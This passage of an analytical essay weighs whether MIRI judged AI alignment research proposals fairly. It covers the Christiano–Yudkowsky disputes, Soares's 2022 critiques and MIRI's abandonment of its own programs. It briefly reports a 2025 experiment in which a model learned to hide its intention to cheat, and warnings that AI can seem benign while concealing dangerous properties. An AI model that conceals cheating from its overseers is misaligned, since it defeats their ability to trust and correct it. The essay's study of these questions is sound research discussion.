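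The drone company's excuse also resembles MIRI's position. MIRI did not know what the new research would lead to, so it gave the public no milestones, and for 2019 it stopped predicting even its public progress. MIRI may have had a private written plan with clear warning signs. If so, it could have published the dates and warning signs without revealing the research.

MIRI was also lenient with itself about competitiveness. In his reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that agent foundations might really help if MIRI planned to do without large-scale machine learning, but that this would be "a very serious handicap". He was not sure that trying to beat Google to AGI without it was more promising than trying to settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. MIRI had already begun looking for an alternative to gradient descent the year before, and it would have needed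 a very large advantage elsewhere to make up for that handicap.

In his 2022 essay, Soares criticized a plan of Hubinger's on grounds that also apply to MIRI. As Soares understood it, Hubinger wanted to find a training method that reliably produces aligned AI and then make it so popular that everyone uses it. Soares said this assumed a solution to the hard problem and added two more steps. But MIRI, in its undisclosed work, also had to find a new method and then persuade the builders of the first AGI to use it. It had no evident advantage in persuading them, since it had given up outreach.

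MIRI was also inconsistent about how much study a fair judgment requires. In 2016 it warned that outsiders would need long discussions to appreciate its work, but Soares based some of his 2022 verdicts on a recent conversation or on his memory of one. He had tried to understand one proposal while its main author was on vacation, and he had forgotten who made another. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting people and said that checking with everyone would have delayed the essay too much.

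Christiano made a related complaint in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that Yudkowsky often shows that one version of an idea fails and then gives up on the whole line of research. Christiano argued that a critic judging a line of research has to ask whether any version could work, including versions that later researchers might invent. MIRI made this allowance for itself in 2020, when some of its staff set out to rescue the undisclosed work.

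A commenter on Soares's essay, from Christiano's Alignment Research Center, applied the demand for explicitness to Soares himself. The commenter thought Soares had not said concretely what the sharp left turn would look like or why existing methods could not handle it. In the commenter's view, Soares did most of his thinking in private, so others saw only the resulting intuitions. Researchers at the center, by contrast, write down specific ways a system might become more capable after training, then check whether their methods would still work. For example, the system might search internally for good plans, or choose how to think by predicting which thoughts will be useful.

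### The reply

MIRI's best defense is that it never offered its research as a solution. At the end of his challenges to Christiano, Yudkowsky wrote, "I can’t point to any MIRI paper that works to align an AGI." He thought it odd to expect a workable scheme from anyone at that stage, and reasonable for a researcher to have ideas that solved some problems, created others and left most untouched, as long as the researcher clearly marked the gaps. Also, the tests in the security dialogues are for people about to build something, and MIRI was not about to build an AGI.

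Christiano answered that he did not think anyone was claiming to have finished either, and that the question was which directions were most promising. If that is a valid defense of MIRI's work, it is also valid for his own.

Yudkowsky seems to have accepted this. He thought amplification could not work in its current form, but he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, and wished Christiano could use more. MIRI asked donors to treat its own research the same way. Amplification would have done about as well as agent foundations on the table's first four tests: it addressed a real difficulty, but it did not yet hold up under strong optimization, had an incomplete argument and might be too slow. Yudkowsky called both programs unfinished and supported both. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against a double standard, because it shows how MIRI treated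 a rival program of similar merit.

In 2022 Bensinger described a rule that makes sense of this. If an idea seemed to have even "a tiny scrap of hope" and needed money, MIRI would try to get it funded, at MIRI or elsewhere. If an idea seemed to have "a significant amount of hope", MIRI would reorganize itself around it. By his account, the undisclosed directions had met the higher standard until late 2020, and nothing met it in 2022.

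A harsh review is therefore compatible with a grant. Soares also wanted many more attempts, even ones he expected to fail. He said he might think the odds were good if there were a hundred fairly independent programs, each of which would help if it worked.

The higher standard is harder to defend. The undisclosed directions are the only research Bensinger named as having met it, and they came from MIRI's own leaders. They met it before they had produced results that MIRI could show anyone, based on intuitions that Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein shared. No outside proposal is known to have received that much trust so early. MIRI may have had better reasons than it could publish. But people also naturally find their own intuitions more convincing than other people's, and nobody outside the group could correct for that. If MIRI favored its own work, it probably did so more when it chose the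 program in 2017 than when it gave the program up.

MIRI's security dialogues contain a good argument for giving up. In the second, the philanthropist hopes that extra effort will raise the drone company's chance of building a secure system from 0 to 10 percent. The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds. If the odds against success are a million to one and good advice makes success five times more likely, they are still 200,000 to one. The same advice would raise a project's chance from 15 percent to about 47 percent. So it makes sense to work hard on projects with a fair chance and abandon hopeless ones. Soares and Yudkowsky followed this advice when they gave up their own project, but they did not say what chance they thought it had left, so readers can't tell which of the two cases it resembled.

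### What the abandonments prove

If MIRI had favored its own work, it would probably have found reasons to continue. The undisclosed research directions were its largest effort, donors were still giving, and hardly anyone outside MIRI could have shown that the work was failing. Stopping and saying so publicly took some honesty. Soares was equally frank about himself in a footnote to his 2022 essay: "I tried to solve the problem myself for a few years, and failed."

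But a judge who rejects every proposal would have dropped the work too. In an example with invented numbers, three kinds of judge are equally likely, and each has a given chance of abandoning a program like MIRI's after three slow years.

| Kind of judge | Probability before | Chance of abandoning the work | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 33% | 90% | 41% |
| Rejects everything | 33% | 100% | 45% |
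| Favors their own work | 33% | 30% | 14% |

MIRI's decision to give up its own research programs makes it much less likely that it favored its own work. The decision is almost no help in telling whether MIRI judged research fairly or would have rejected any program, though it is slightly better evidence for the second.

In 2017 MIRI's leaders believed in a program enough to build the organization around it, which is some evidence that MIRI didn't reject everything. However, they may have changed since, and people can be too hopeful about their own idea and then, once it fails, too pessimistic about everyone's.

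Soares and Yudkowsky clearly applied the test about time to the undisclosed directions, and later to agent foundations, but there is no sign that they dropped either for failing one of the other tests. The machine learning agenda ended mostly because Taylor could not see how to make progress, so its end shows little about how MIRI's leaders judge proposals.

Christiano also questioned whether MIRI's failures reveal much about alignment. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he argued that Yudkowsky's confidence that alignment is very hard rests largely on his own attempts. Society has spent very little effort on the problem, and Christiano thought MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. On this view, MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility is weak evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

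In 2022, Soares wrote that the alignment problem was "normally hard" and that people were neglecting it. If so, his own failure mainly suggests that a few people working for a few years were not enough. Christiano agreed that many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision. The two sides agreed on much of the criticism but disagreed about how much hope was left.

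### Whether anyone can test the pessimism

To tell a fair judge from one who rejects everything, it helps to know what the judge would accept. MIRI's leaders did name some things. Soares said it would be "an enormous advance" if people could build an AGI that predictably made as much diamond as possible, even after its capabilities began to generalize. And Yudkowsky listed what would make him start to take a practical interest in amplification:

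- AI systems can learn imperfect imitations of people, and of groups of such imitations, before some unaligned AI ends the world.
- The imitations keep the good qualities of the people they copy.
- Groups of them are capable enough to do something that protects the world, and the good intentions of the members carry over to the group.
- There is a way to trust the system that does the imitating, or to pick out honest systems, without needing too many people or too much computing power.

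These are real standards that someone could in principle meet. But for most of them, people could confirm success only with systems near or beyond human ability, when a mistake might already be disastrous.

Researchers can test parts of them earlier, and Christiano offered to. He suggested finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running experiments on them, but first he wanted to know more precisely what Yudkowsky thought would fail. Yudkowsky's own example, inventing a new training method, was far beyond the AI of 2018.

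In 2018 Yudkowsky called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate people so well that the copies stayed smart and good even in strange conditions. Language models have since become very capable, which roughly tests that claim. By 2022 Christiano saw their progress as significant evidence that imitating human thought might be a competitive way to build advanced AI, and put the chance at about 50 percent. Yudkowsky's claim now looks weaker on intelligence. It has held up better on goodness, because he had warned that a system can pass for human and still have dangerous properties that nobody notices. The 2025 experiment in which a model learned to hide its intention to cheat is a small example of the kind of problem he had in mind.

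Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky rarely makes predictions precise enough to score, and thought he would have gotten many wrong over the previous decade if he had. He gave two examples of Yudkowsky's predictions that he considered wrong: that physicists were mistaken about the Higgs boson, which they later found, and that AGI would probably come from a small group and not a large industry. A critic chose these examples, and one has nothing to do with AI, so they are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's judgment of alignment research. A longer list, with probabilities recorded in advance, would have been fairer to both of them.

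Soares explained why he could not offer much of a test of his view. Some people told him that if he was right, they would see warning signs, such as unexpected trouble getting language models to answer ethical questions. He replied that his view did not predict this, and that people should not expect much more evidence than they already had. That position is coherent, since a danger that appears only at high levels of capability will not show up at low ones. It also means good behavior by today's systems is hardly evidence against his view.

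The problem came up again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Nobody can safely test that claim, so readers have argued about what would refute it on paper, and they disagree about what "current techniques" includes. If it means only what the leading companies plan to do, a better plan wouldn't prove the book wrong. If it means everything people could do with today's methods, a single sound plan would be enough to refute it. But somebody would still have to judge whether the plan was sound, and Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept the judgment of people who they think miss the hard parts of alignment.

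The judgment of MIRI's leaders would be easier to test than their forecast. They could read early descriptions of research programs in fields such as cryptography, without knowing how each one turned out, and say which had significant hope of success. Their low opinion of alignment proposals would be weaker evidence against those proposals if they rejected the later successes as readily as the failures, and stronger evidence if they could tell the two apart, though alignment may differ from cryptography in ways that matter.
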